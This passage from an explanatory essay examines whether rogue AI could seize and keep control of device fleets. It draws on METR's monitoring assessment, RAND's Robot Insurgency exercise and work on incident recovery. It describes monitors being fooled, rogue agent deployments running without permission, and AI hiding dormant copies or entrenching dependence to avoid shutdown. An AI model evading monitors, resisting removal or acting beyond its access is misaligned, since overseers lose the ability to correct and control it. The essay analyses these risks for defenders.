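Defenders have a realistic chance of catching such an attempt by monitoring the AI. METR found that the most advanced models of early 2026 did their difficult reasoning in ordinary language, which people or other programs can read. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI managed to disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately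 if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they plan in reasoning that monitors can read.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a control loop in which an organisation has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and then intervene. A failure at any step breaks the loop, so noticing an attack is not enough to stop it. A grid operator might see at once that its meters were disconnecting homes, then lose an hour deciding whether to shut down the system that sends commands to the meters.

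RAND has rehearsed the decision-making in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of about two hours each, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were researchers and analysts.

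Each run had two turns. In the first, an attack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. In the second, a week later, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through systems around the world and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knew their goals.

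The participants found that they lacked much of what they needed.

| What participants lacked | Why they wanted it |
|---|---|
| Quick attribution | The right responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible |
| Targeted shutdown | They wanted to stop dangerous systems without stopping everything |
| Backup systems | Finance, food and health care might be too badly compromised to repair |
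| Trusted communications | The AI agents had probably compromised ordinary networks |
| A response plan | Nobody had worked out how to find, track and shut down compromised machines |

Attribution caused the most difficulty. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had. They looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

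Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their judgement depends on the scenario, which began with the AI agents already controlling systems everywhere. The exercise is useful evidence of how unprepared the US government was, but it isn't evidence that such an attack is likely. Smith and colleagues set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026 to make participants think about the near future, and nothing like it happened then.

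The exercise may also make disconnection look harder than it is. The participants played national officials, who would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign, to shut anything down. But the people closest to a device can often disconnect it without asking the government, as Kaseya's customers did. This is a good answer to the fourth premise when devices work offline and somebody is still able to disconnect them, but it works poorly for a phone, or for a meter that has already cut the supply.

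### Whether control would last

No recorded incident so far involves an AI keeping control of a fleet despite its owners' efforts to recover it. The Amazon agent caused an outage, and the agents at Hugging Face lost their access within days. Even the human attackers at Viasat and Stryker mostly caused disruption rather than gaining lasting control.

An outage can take control away from people without giving any to an AI. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a bus company whose buses won't start has lost control because it can't run its timetable, even if nobody else controls the buses.

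Control also exists at different levels. The bus company may have lost control of its fleet while the city can still move people by train, and the national government may hardly be affected. The definition usefully includes disruption, but it also makes "loss of control" cover everything from a cancelled bus to the end of human government. Evidence that small losses can happen shouldn't count as evidence that large ones can.

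Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe becomes permanent only if a harmful event spreads, people fail to stop it, and recovery also fails. By that standard, financial collapse, a communications failure or even an unprecedented global disaster doesn't by itself show that humanity would die out or lose its future. A wiped fleet of laptops, however large, is therefore weak evidence for a permanent takeover. Anyone arguing for that conclusion has to explain why people could not rebuild.

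Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In every fleet compromise known so far, regaining control was at most extremely costly. Gruetzemacher argues that an out-of-control AI would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate worldwide. An AI that caused a long blackout would endanger its own data centres, so seizing the power grid to do damage is quite different from seizing it to keep control.

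The same dependence gives people a way to stop such an AI. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power and production, which could kill many people. A government might therefore hesitate, which would help the AI. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies in advance, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to order one.

Recovery also has to remove the intruder, not just undo its effects. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and return when people relax their precautions. A device maker could then restore a million controllers from a build system that was still compromised. Human intruders pose the same problem, but an AI that could copy itself might hide in more places.

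METR's assessment is the most direct evidence on whether an AI could keep control of an update channel. METR judged that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The assessment covered computers inside AI companies, but an AI trying to keep control of a carmaker's update server would face similar efforts to remove it.

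That finding warrants caution for two reasons. First, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, and it planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Second, the companies could withdraw without explanation and redact their own information, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

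The fourth and fifth premises are also hard to satisfy together. An AI that acts within minutes can act faster than people can respond, but a sudden change to thousands of devices makes it obvious that something is wrong. To keep control, an AI has to avoid notice or make itself very hard to remove, and current systems seem weak at both.

An AI that was given access for its work could avoid this conflict, because it wouldn't have to hurry or hide. Suppose a device maker lets an AI write, test and release its firmware, and after some years none of the staff can do the job without the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of dependence across a whole economy, where switching the AI off becomes too disruptive to consider. The maker could still revoke the AI's access, but its devices would then go without security fixes until people had learned the work again. A maker can test for this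 dependence by having its staff occasionally release an update without the AI.
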